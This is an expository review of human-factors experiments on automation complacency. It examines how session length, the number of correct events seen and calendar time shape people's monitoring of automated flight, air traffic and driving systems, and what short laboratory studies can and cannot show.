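# Session length and long-term exposure in studies of automation reliance

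## Three measures of exposure, and why most experiments are short

Automation takes over part of a task a person would otherwise do, such as holding an aircraft's altitude, diagnosing a fault in a chemical plant, keeping a car in its lane or writing computer code. The person usually remains responsible for the result and has to notice the automation's mistakes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long doubted that people do this well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Many experiments since then have measured how much people trust automation, how closely they check it and how often they miss its failures.

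Most of these experiments are short, and most participants have never used the system before. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants looked at 150 images and then completed 40 recognition trials, choosing between two images each time with advice from an automated aid. The whole session took about half an hour. The trials averaged just under nine minutes for in-person participants and just under fourteen for remote ones. An operator at work, by contrast, may use one system for months without seeing it fail.

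De Jong (2026) writes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that single sessions are also the norm in research on AI advice, where researchers measure accuracy, reliance and trust immediately after exposure and cannot tell whether the effects persist. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) notes that most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours. Even within a session, researchers often measure only once, and about a third of the user studies in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) did so for trust. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 of them (18.6%) addressed possible changes in people's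 behaviour as they keep using the algorithm.

### Terms

Trust is a person's attitude towards the automation, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system, following its advice, or leaving its work unchecked. Trust can change while reliance stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants' trust in a diagnostic aid slowly recovered after a failure, while their checking stayed nearly complete.

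Complacency means checking automation less than the situation calls for, so that the person misses its failures or catches them late. Researchers usually study it through failure injection, in which they make the automation fail at a chosen moment and record whether the participant notices. The first failure is special because the participant has seen only correct performance until then, a period called error-free exposure. Each participant can supply only one first failure, because afterwards they know from experience that the system can go wrong.

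### Minutes, events and months

"Long exposure" can refer to the minutes a person has spent on the task without a break, to the number of correct events they have seen, or to the calendar time since they first used the system. Satellite navigation shows how far these can diverge. Take a district nurse who drives twenty minutes to a new address and twenty minutes back every working day, a lorry driver on the first day with a new device, and a parent who switches the system on once a year for the drive to the coast. With ten instructions on each of the nurse's trips, 220 working days a year, and plausible figures for the other two, their exposure looks like this:

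| Driver | Minutes without a break | Correct instructions seen | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 20 | 4,400 | 1 year |
| Lorry driver | 270 | 60 | 1 day |
| Parent | 120 | 100 | 5 years |

Each of the three has the longest exposure on a different measure. Suppose the system sends them all towards a closed bridge, and they all drive past the warning sign. The lorry driver may be tired. The nurse has learned to expect correct instructions, and the parent may have forgotten that the maps go out of date. A researcher who knew only that each had "long exposure" could not tell these explanations apart.

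Minutes on task matter because of fatigue and the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of the decrement in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes it as robust after the first half hour. The review reprints curves from three laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% to about 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to slightly above 50% within two hours. Mackworth also found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decrement. A good break can therefore undo the effect of minutes on task, while correct events and months continue to accumulate. Practice can have the opposite effect to time on watch. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one researcher reported that people detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms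 from one day to the next.

Researchers still disagree about why detection falls during a watch. Observers may become worse at telling signals from other events, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. They may also stop attending to the display at times, which would be hard to distinguish from complacency in an experiment that records only missed signals. It is also unclear how much of this applies to driving. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic vigilance task and looked for them in 39 driving tasks from published experiments. On average they could confirm 36% of the features. Only 21% of the driving tasks had a stated signal rate, so for the rest, readers could learn how long people drove but not how many signals they had to detect.

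The number of correct events also matters because people use it to learn how reliable the system is. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during an automated drive in a simulator and found that it increased. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple model of this learning. A person who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then sees it perform correctly *n* times in a row, should put the chance of failure next time at 1/(*n* + 2). After 40 correct trials that is about 2.4%. After the nurse's 4,400 instructions it is about 0.02%. Although real people do not calculate like this, the rule suggests that 40 trials are enough to learn that a system is mostly right, but may not be enough to make failure seem so unlikely that checking is no longer worth the effort.

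As calendar time passes, users form habits, forget the system's limits, and lose practice. Cabrall and colleagues set out Bainbridge's account of lost practice. An operator who now monitors a process instead of controlling it must still take over when something goes wrong, but manual skills degrade without use. Judgement in unusual situations also depends on experience of normal running, which the operator no longer gets because the automation handles it. De Jong raises a related worry that people who are repeatedly prompted to reflect before accepting AI advice may learn to answer the prompt without thinking. This kind of habit depends on the number of repetitions as well as the number of months, so a study needs people with different patterns of use, like the nurse and the parent, to separate the two.

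Some effects on unaided work appear much sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports harm after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, in experiments with 1,222 participants on mathematics and reading tasks. The researchers ask what prolonged use would do. Fifteen minutes is too short for a skill to decay through disuse, so the harm probably has another cause, and the result cannot simply be scaled up to a year of use.

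Wang and Baiocchi offer a more formal way to separate first use from continued use. They consider a person's *t*-th decision and compare its outcome under different histories, averaged over people:

- The immediate effect, δ, compares someone who gets the algorithm's advice for the first time at decision *t* with someone who has never had it.
- The habituation effect, Δ, compares someone who has had advice on every decision up to and including *t* with that first-time user.
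- The global effect, τ, compares having advice throughout with never having it.
- The skilling effect, λ, compares someone who loses the advice at decision *t*, after having it on every earlier one, with someone who never had it.

By definition, τ = δ + Δ. Suppose that advice raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points on first use, and that habituation later lowers it by 12. The global effect is a loss of 2 points, but a trial confined to first use would record a gain of 10. Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating the terms separately by randomising when each person starts and stops receiving advice. However, their *t* counts decisions, so a hundred decisions have the same *t* whether they are made in one afternoon or over a year. A researcher studying how knowledge fades still has to record the dates.

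### Why sessions are short

Cost is the most obvious reason for keeping experiments short. Manzey and colleagues paid 56 engineering students €70 each in their first experiment, a total of €3,920 before staff time and equipment. Participants in the second experiment came on three days but spent two of the three sessions on familiarisation and practice. Driving simulators can also make people feel ill. To reduce sickness, *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* had participants drive only a few hundred metres before each hazard, with a short break between scenarios.

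Longer studies also lose participants, sometimes within days. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians rated an AI clinical assistant in a diary over five days. Of the 28 participants, 10 made entries on all five. The researchers tested for change over time using those 10 and found no significant trend, but a test on so few people could easily miss one. If the physicians who had come to like the tool less were also the ones who skipped entries, the data would not show it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term Measurements* that in controlled studies lasting weeks, people who know that researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently from people who use a system for their own purposes. This is a problem for research on complacency because a participant who feels observed may well check the system more than usual.

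The number of failures available to study is also limited. A hundred participants give at most a hundred first failures, however long the sessions last. If automation failed as rarely in the laboratory as it does at work, most sessions would end without a failure. Experimenters therefore make critical events more common. Grier et al. (2003), in *Vigilance is effortful not mindless*, put the usual share of critical signals in laboratory vigilance research at 2% to 5% of events, and note that the share outside the laboratory may be lower still. Frequent failures give researchers more data but shorten error-free exposure, so a participant who sees a failure in the first ten minutes is no longer in the position of an operator who has not seen one all year.

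Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of time and experience usually develop over months and years at work, while laboratory experiments have to simulate them "within a couple of hours". They find it difficult to assess how this affected the strength of their results. The only specific effect they suspect was understated is the difficulty of returning to manual control after the automation failed, which was comparatively weak in the laboratory and may be greater in real work. That seems plausible for a skill that declines with disuse. It is harder to guess whether longer use would make people check the automation more or less, because months of use give them time to become careless but also to learn where a system tends to go wrong.

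### When a missed failure counts as complacency

A short session can show whether someone missed a failure, but a miss alone does not establish complacency. The standard definition comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) restate it in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* as three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less often than some optimal or normative rate, and this leads to a performance failure. The failure may be a missed event, a slow response or a commission error (following a wrong recommendation). Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome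 it.

The second part of the definition is the difficult one, because most experiments record misses without establishing how often the operator should have looked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage that appears in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. They argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator looked less often than they should have. Someone with several displays to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so even a perfect schedule will miss some events. If a fault shows on a display for 10 seconds, and the operator's other work makes one glance a minute the best possible schedule, the operator will catch one such fault in six. Missing the other five is no sign of complacency, but an experimenter who counted only misses would report a detection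 rate of 17% and wrongly conclude that the operator was complacent.

Merritt and colleagues make a similar criticism: inferring complacency from an error is somewhat circular when the error is already part of the definition. Eye tracking helps because it records where people look, and studies that use it have found that people who miss automation failures look at the automated display less than people who catch them. But eye tracking doesn't show how much looking would have been enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate this for a simulated flight task in which one of several jobs is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In existing data, participants with constantly reliable automation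 had monitored less efficiently by this standard than the others, as the complacency account would predict. They also became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacency caused their poor monitoring.

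## Half-hour sessions on a simulated flight task

Much of the laboratory evidence on complacency comes from a desktop computer program that NASA developed so that people who are not pilots could do work resembling a flight crew's. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes its parts. In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target near the centre. In another, the participant has to keep two fuel tanks at about 2,500 units each by switching on pumps, which sometimes break down. The tanks drain at 800 units a minute by default, so a neglected tank would be empty in about three minutes. A third window holds four gauges whose pointers normally wander around the middle of the scale. When a pointer begins to wander around a point above or below the middle, the participant presses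 the key for that gauge.

Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America automated the gauges and left tracking and fuel to the participant. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure. In every ten minutes, 16 malfunctions pushed a pointer off centre. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer before the fault cleared by itself. Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters then told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel, since the gauges were now automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for catching faults it missed.

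### Constant and alternating reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people each completed four 30-minute sessions. In the experiment with all three tasks, the researchers varied the automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it corrected, across 24 participants. Reliability stayed at 87.5% for some participants, leaving them two failures to catch every ten minutes, and at 56.25% for others, leaving them seven. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

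The researchers expected constant reliability, at any level, to make detection worse. They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form an impression of a device when they first encounter it and stop questioning that impression if the device keeps behaving the same way. Reliability that changed every ten minutes should prevent this, so the groups should perform equally at first and differ more over time.

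In the first ten minutes, failure detection did not differ significantly between participants whose automation alternated in reliability and those whose automation had constant reliability. In each of the 11 later blocks, the alternating-reliability group detected significantly more failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. According to the published abstract, the gap began at about 20 minutes, slightly later than in the 1992 report, but in both accounts it began within the first session.

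Both groups tracked the target and managed the fuel equally well. This helps answer the objection that a missed failure does not prove complacency unless the operator should have looked more often. With the same workload and instructions, the participants whose automation alternated in reliability caught about four failures in five without doing their other tasks any worse. The other group could apparently have caught more failures without performing measurably worse on those tasks. However, the researchers did not record where anyone looked, so less frequent checking is only inferred from the misses.

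The role of correct performance is less clear. If seeing the automation succeed makes people careless, participants who met seven failures every ten minutes should have stayed more alert than those who met two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, which they called somewhat surprising. They used the result to rule out the possibility that participants with alternating reliability did better only because they met more failures. But if the 24 participants were divided evenly, each constant level had only six people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Participants may also have underestimated how often the automation failed, because nothing showed them that they had missed a failure. The green light stayed on, and the pointer returned to normal ten seconds later.

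For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to handle every malfunction themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but did not reach the level of the alternating group, although both had detected faults about equally well during manual practice. Each miss now counted in full, whereas the constant-reliability group's earlier misses had a limited effect because the automation was running. When automation corrects 87.5% of malfunctions, a person who catches half of the rest raises the total to about 94%, and a person who catches none leaves it at 87.5%.

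In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This is the main evidence that complacency of this kind depends on other tasks competing for attention. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges from the edge of the screen, where they might have been hard to see during the tracking task, to the centre. Participants still monitored poorly under constant reliability. However, that experiment had no group at a constant 56.25%. Its alternating group had an average of 4.5 failures to catch every ten minutes, against two in the constant group, so the frequency of failures could account for some of the difference between the groups.

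### Two failures in two hours

A few years earlier, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for complacency in a longer session and found little. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had 90 seconds to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. For half the students, a computer aid announced these pairs but missed two of them, one in the first half hour and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other students searched without help, so the researchers could compare how both groups handled the same pairs.

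Students with the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (87.5%). Students without it detected 36 (90%). All the undetected pairs, in both groups, came in the last half hour. Average detection times differed more:

| Group | First missed pair | Second missed pair |
|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 28.2 s | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 14.1 s | 23.9 s |

Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to widen as students came to depend on the aid. Instead, it was significant only for the first missed pair and then narrowed, mainly because the unaided students slowed down. The aided students were about as slow at the end as at the start. Their times for the first pair had a standard deviation of 19 seconds, against about 7 for the unaided students, and a few took very long. That would fit with some of them having already stopped searching for themselves, though the researchers could not check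 this.

According to Prinzel, Parasuraman's group thought that these students escaped complacency because the session was relatively short and they had only one monitoring task. The session's length is an unconvincing explanation because participants in the 1993 experiment also worked for two hours in total, and those whose automation had constant reliability fell behind in the first of their four sessions. The absence of competing tasks is a more plausible explanation, given how well people monitored the gauges when they had nothing else to do. Thackray and Touchstone offered another possibility. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the task, and students in their experiments tended to take such roles seriously.

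A two-hour session can also include few correct alerts. The first pair that the aid missed was the sixth or seventh critical event of the session, and some of the earlier events were ones the aid was not meant to announce, so a student could have seen at most five correct alerts by then. Before the second miss, nearly two hours in, the student could have seen about twenty. The students had plenty of time to get tired but little reason to conclude that the aid was dependable, so a result of "no complacency" from such a session does not carry over to an aid that has given thousands of correct alerts. Thackray and Touchstone were cautious for a similar reason. They expected future air traffic systems to fail extremely rarely, and thought that settling the question might take lengthy field studies with occasional failures introduced into real or highly realistic work.

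### One failure per session

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed unrealistically often. The more reliable version failed every five minutes on average, and the less reliable one about every 86 seconds. Molloy and Parasuraman estimated that a critical event in real monitoring work may occur about once in two weeks. In two weeks of work, or 80 hours, the more reliable version would have failed 960 times.

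People are less likely to report a signal when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets among the displays from 2% to 36%. Both correct detections and false alarms rose with the share of targets. So an experiment with frequent failures may make people look like better monitors than they would be at work. It could also make them look worse, if people with a demanding second task decide that they cannot keep up with so many faults and stop trying to catch them.

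Some researchers had already worked with very rare signals. In 1970 Loeb and Binford published a monitoring experiment with one signal per hour. At that rate, an hour of testing yields one yes-or-no result per person, which is too little to plot how that person's detection declines. Researchers instead have to compare failures that come early for some people, or in some sessions, with failures that come late in others.

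*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) used this method with 36 students. The automation failed once in each 30-minute session, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. Each student did a simple monitoring task, a complex monitoring task by itself ("single-complex"), or complex monitoring alongside other work ("multicomplex"). Detection was lower under automation than in manual practice in all three groups, falling from 83% to 42% in one, from 83% to 58% in another, and from 100% to 88% in the third.

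In the simple and multicomplex conditions, more students detected an early failure than a late one. In the single-complex condition, they did equally well at both times. The multicomplex result extends the 1993 finding to automation that fails only once in a session. The result for the simple condition does not fit well with the view that complacency needs competing tasks, because these students had nothing else to attend to and still did worse late in the session. Their decline looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, perhaps caused by a dull task. Electronics360 reported a similar decline in a simulated driving experiment by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech University, in which 60 drivers watched for hazards that a partially automated vehicle had missed. The drivers did not have to steer, brake or accelerate, yet their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% during a 40-minute drive.

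Comparing early and late failures cannot show whether longer watching or more exposure to correct performance did the harm in the multicomplex condition, because students who met the failure late had experienced both. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary the number of correct events while keeping the session length fixed, for example by giving one group twice as many malfunctions for the automation to handle in the same half hour.

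The groups were also small, with about a dozen students each. Counting each student once, a detection rate of 42% is five people out of twelve, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 72%. A rate of 58% is seven people, with an interval of about 28% to 85%, so those two groups differ by only two people. The drop from 83% to 42% is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates could easily differ with a different dozen students, and splitting a group's results into early and late failures leaves even less data for each estimate.

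No whole number of people out of twelve gives 88%, but 21 out of 24 does, and 42% and 58% match 10 and 14 out of 24. This suggests that twelve students each met a failure in two separate sessions. If so, half of the failures were not the student's first, and the detection rate for first failures may have been lower than the combined rate.

### The case for half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman defended short sessions by arguing that the vigilance decrement is mostly complete by 30 minutes and that people at work seldom keep watch for longer than that without a break. A longer session would then cost more to run without adding much information.

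The claim about the decrement is well supported. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council book about tank crews and similar teams, traces this research to the Second World War. British airborne radar observers were missing more submarines as their patrols went on, so the Royal Air Force asked for a study, which led to Norman Mackworth's experiments. The chapter also cites Teichner, who reported in 1974 that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

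But the decline does not always stop there. Mackworth's observers lost about 10% of their accuracy in the first half hour and declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, unaided students took an average of 19.8 seconds to detect two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. Detection times had risen fairly steadily over two hours in their earlier studies. The unaided students did not slow down significantly on an easier event, three Xs that replaced an aircraft's altitude on the screen. How long performance keeps falling thus seems to depend on how much the observer has to work out. Noticing an automated system's mistake is often more like comparing altitudes than spotting Xs, so half an hour may be too short for some of the most important tasks.

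The argument about breaks also fits some jobs better than others. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes soldiers who became slower to detect targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty. The researchers who tested them recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less, which suggests that some soldiers stood guard for longer. It is more believable that uninterrupted watching lasts no more than half an hour in a control room, where there are colleagues, telephone calls and other work.

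Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) showed that a change of activity can also help people monitor automation. All groups detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the automated task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures when the automation returned. The manual work may have relieved the monotony, or it may have reminded people what a fault looks like and that faults still happen. A break away from the screen might do as much good if monotony was the problem, but it would not be enough if people needed the reminder.

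Even where the defence succeeds, it covers only time on task, because the count of correct events keeps growing across breaks. Suppose an operator monitors gauges like those in the 1993 experiment, with 96 malfunctions an hour, and the automation misses one every two weeks. After 80 working hours, the operator has seen it handle 7,680 malfunctions. A student in a half-hour session at the same rate, with the only automation failure at the 20-minute mark, has seen it handle 32 by then. By Laplace's rule, the student should put the chance of failure at the next malfunction at about 3%, and the operator at about 0.013%, though both may have been watching for 20 minutes since their last break.

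The half-hour figure may depend on how often signals appear in the laboratory. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, growing reluctance to report signals often explains the decrement, perhaps because people gradually learn how rare the signals are. The three classic curves reprinted in *The vigilance decrement* come from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. An observer can learn that rate in half an hour, but would need much longer to learn that a signal comes once in two weeks. If this learning drives the decline, the decline could continue for months at work, despite breaks.

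People carry what they learn about the frequency of signals into later watches. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the frequency in the test. An operator with a year of nearly faultless automation may therefore start each watch at a lower level of detection than a student who has just practised catching faults. A half-hour experiment with students measures how far detection falls from their starting point, but not where the operator would start.

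Long practice can also help. In a 1981 experiment described in the same chapter, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise the targets almost without effort. The vigilance decrement then disappeared for those targets. But this kind of practice requires seeing the targets many times, and an operator whose automation fails once in two weeks would see about 26 failures a year, or fewer if some go unnoticed.

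Reproducing the two-week interval in an experiment with 36 participants would take 2,880 hours of monitoring to collect one failure per person, with an average wait of 80 working hours for each failure. Half-hour sessions provide the same number of failures in 18 hours. Bringing the same people back a few times before the failure occurs would take less time than reproducing the full interval. Bailey (2004) did this in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, with a single failure over three sessions.

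## One to three sessions with automation that almost never fails

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, reported the two experiments from Bailey's dissertation. Participants controlled a simulated flight by hand while watching several aircraft displays for failures. The researchers examined the effects of the automation's reliability, the difficulty of monitoring and participants' growing experience. In the second experiment, they also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

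One failure in three sessions is much closer to the reliability of real equipment. On the gauges that Parasuraman's group used in 1993, three half-hour sessions would contain 144 malfunctions. Automation that corrected all but one of them would have a reliability of 99.3%, compared with 87.5% for the more reliable version that year.

Participants monitored poorly when the automation was realistically reliable. According to Bailey, their monitoring of highly reliable systems also kept getting worse with experience. Difficulty was one of the most important factors, as participants did worse on the more demanding monitoring tasks and continued to decline on them with experience. Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students also slowed down significantly only on the harder of their two tasks.

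The 1993 experiment found no significant difference between its two constant levels of reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation Induced Complacency*, compared three levels of reliability on a flight task with 120 people and found that high constant reliability increased complacency. This result and Bailey's make it likely that reliability matters and that the 1993 experiment was too small to show it.

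Continued decline over several sessions is harder to explain by time on watch alone. A break can undo the vigilance decrement, so participants should do better when they return from one. If they do not, they have probably carried something over from the earlier sessions, such as the expectation that the automation will work. They may also have become bored with the experiment. Bailey links the continued decline to highly reliable systems in particular, which fits expectation better than boredom, although automation that hardly ever fails may also be the most boring to watch.

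In both experiments, participants trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but monitored it less well. Participants who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation also monitored less well overall. Trust may have made them careless, but poor monitoring could also have kept their trust high, because someone who misses a failure has no reason to trust the system less.

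### A miss and a false alarm in 40 minutes

Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, found evidence for this second direction. Seventy-three people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Trust rose among participants who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. A trust rating after a failure therefore depends partly on whether the person noticed it. To find out whether trust leads people to miss failures, researchers need ratings from before the failure.

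Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. With 73 participants, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 24% to 46% and from about 56% to 77%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A false alarm gives the operator something to check, whereas a miss is likely to be noticed only by someone who is already examining the feed. An experiment that injected only false alarms could therefore make operators look much more watchful than they are.

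Participants who caught the first of the two mistakes would have trusted the system less, and probably been more suspicious of it, when the second occurred. At least one of the two detection rates may therefore be higher than it would have been for people who had seen no failures.

Foroughi and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. Those who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centred on it. The scan pattern result is ambiguous because one of those two minutes came after the false alarm. A person who has just caught the automation in a mistake may well start checking everything else, so the complex scanning could be a result of the detection.

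The automation in this experiment was unusually reliable, even by this research group's standards. In an earlier study, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues gave 96 people several displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. An operator would soon discover that such displays make mistakes. In the later experiment, the automation made only two mistakes in 40 minutes, so many participants could finish the session without discovering that it made any.

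### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Drivers can also fail to act on a hazard they have seen. On the AstaZero test track in Sweden, researchers asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that steered itself and followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After about 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds before reaching it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible from a curve, 14 seconds before the car would reach it.

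In the first of three experiments, the researchers gave 30 drivers only general instructions to supervise and told them to keep their hands off the wheel. Eleven drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and the longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically in this experiment, so nobody hit anything, but only one driver began steering before the car braked.

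The car did not brake for the obstacle in the other two experiments. All 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away for too long, and 30 of them also received reminders to hold the wheel. Sixteen drivers had read a two-page manual about their responsibilities and the car's limitations. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, which told them that the car could not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer themselves. Twenty-one drivers (28%) still crashed:

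| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between these groups were not significant, though with 15 drivers per group the study could have missed a moderate benefit from training or reminders. The reminders did make drivers look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers in the first experiment.

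Holding the wheel seems to have been a sign that a driver was about to act, but it did not make drivers act. Among the 16 drivers who had read the manual, all 11 who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who crashed did. But nine of the 30 drivers who received reminders to hold the wheel still crashed, and seven of those nine had their hands on it.

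The five who hit the bag after reading the manual were all looking at the road during the last five seconds. Interviews suggested that many of the drivers who crashed had expected the car to avoid the obstacle, or realised too late that it would not. Their mental model, or working picture of what the automation does and where its limits lie, was wrong. This differs from complacency in the usual sense, because a driver can check the road often enough and still leave the response to the car. Eye movements alone would have suggested that these drivers were attentive.

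Looking away still played some part. Among the 60 drivers who received the training, 38% of those who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Wrong expectations therefore cannot account for every crash, and some drivers may have lost time they needed by looking away.

The half hour of smooth driving may have given drivers the wrong expectation. One driver explained that the car had made no errors until then. But no group met the obstacle after two minutes, and no group drove the same route by hand. Without either comparison, it is impossible to tell how many of the 21 crashes were due to the half hour of smooth driving. Drivers may also have arrived with high expectations of the car, or have taken the obstacle less seriously because they were on a test track. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had deliberately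 not intervened.

Those 16 drivers had already seen one failure. After about 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. About 15 minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. The researchers suggested that experience of one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that trust may have recovered between the two. The drift may also have taught the drivers who did not intervene that the car would correct its own mistakes, because it steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds.

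Across these two experiments, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it at 3.8. Both groups gave their ratings after the event, as in the search-feed experiment, but here the drivers who crashed had just experienced the car's failure. Their high ratings may describe what they had expected beforehand, but may also be partly a justification, since "I trusted the car" is an easier explanation to give than "I wasn't paying attention".

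### Longer training and repeated sessions

Large failures of detection or response can occur without months of use. Two-thirds of Foroughi's participants failed to identify a miss within 40 minutes, and more than a quarter of the drivers without automatic braking crashed after half an hour. To learn whether more use makes these failures worse, researchers have to vary the amount of use or measure the same people again.

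Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 people aged 19 to 25 10 minutes of manual practice, then either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automated gauges. Everyone then completed two 30-minute test sessions while also doing tracking and fuel management tasks. As in the 1993 study, the automation's reliability was constant at 87.5% for half the participants and alternated for the rest. The researchers expected longer training to reduce complacency.

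Average detection was 49.1% after short training and 50.8% after long training, which was not a significant difference. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 11 points better with long training. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one in either direction remains possible. Longer training did improve reaction times and fuel management, so participants learned something from the extra half hour. According to Singh and colleagues, an earlier study also found that extended manual training did not reduce complacency.

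Whether reliability was constant or alternating made a much larger difference than the length of training. Participants detected 40.9% of failures when reliability was constant and 59.1% when it alternated. In the constant-reliability groups, detection also fell by 23% to 40% during the test. If accumulated experience with the automation had caused this decline, people with an extra half hour of training should have done worse. But they detected 42.5% of failures, compared with 39.2% for those with short training. The decline was therefore probably due more to fatigue or boredom than to total exposure.

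Participants apparently did not notice their poor performance. Their ratings of their own performance rose from 60 before the test to 76 afterwards, which the researchers interpret as greater satisfaction. They also rated the work less mentally demanding and less frustrating. An operator who feels more comfortable after an hour may therefore be missing more failures than at the start, so self-ratings are a poor substitute for testing operators with injected failures.

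The result for training seems to conflict with Bailey's finding that monitoring kept declining with experience. But an extra half hour teaches people less about automation that fails often. In its general form, Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure next time at (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), after *f* failures in *n* trials. With 48 malfunctions every half hour, the estimates would change as follows:

| Automation | After 30 minutes | After 60 minutes |
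|---|---|---|
| Corrects 87.5% of malfunctions | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Corrects every malfunction so far | 2.0% | 1.0% |

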